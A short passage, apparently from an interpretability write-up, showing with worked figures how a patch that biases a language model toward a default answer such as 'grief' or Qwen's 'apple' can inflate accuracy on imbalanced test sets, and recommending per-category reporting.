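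The same thing could happen in an emotion experiment if a patch made the model answer "grief" by default. Suppose the unpatched model correctly labels 40% of the texts for each emotion, and the patch raises this to 90% for grief but lowers it to 10% for rage and joy. If 60% of the test texts are about grief, accuracy rises by 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18 percentage points, which looks like a substantial generic gain. With equal numbers of grief, rage and joy texts, accuracy falls by about 3 points. Qwen's tendency to answer "apple" after an injection is a similar default, and would look like successful identification in a test where many of the injected concepts were apples. Reporting results separately for each target category makes such a default easy to see.
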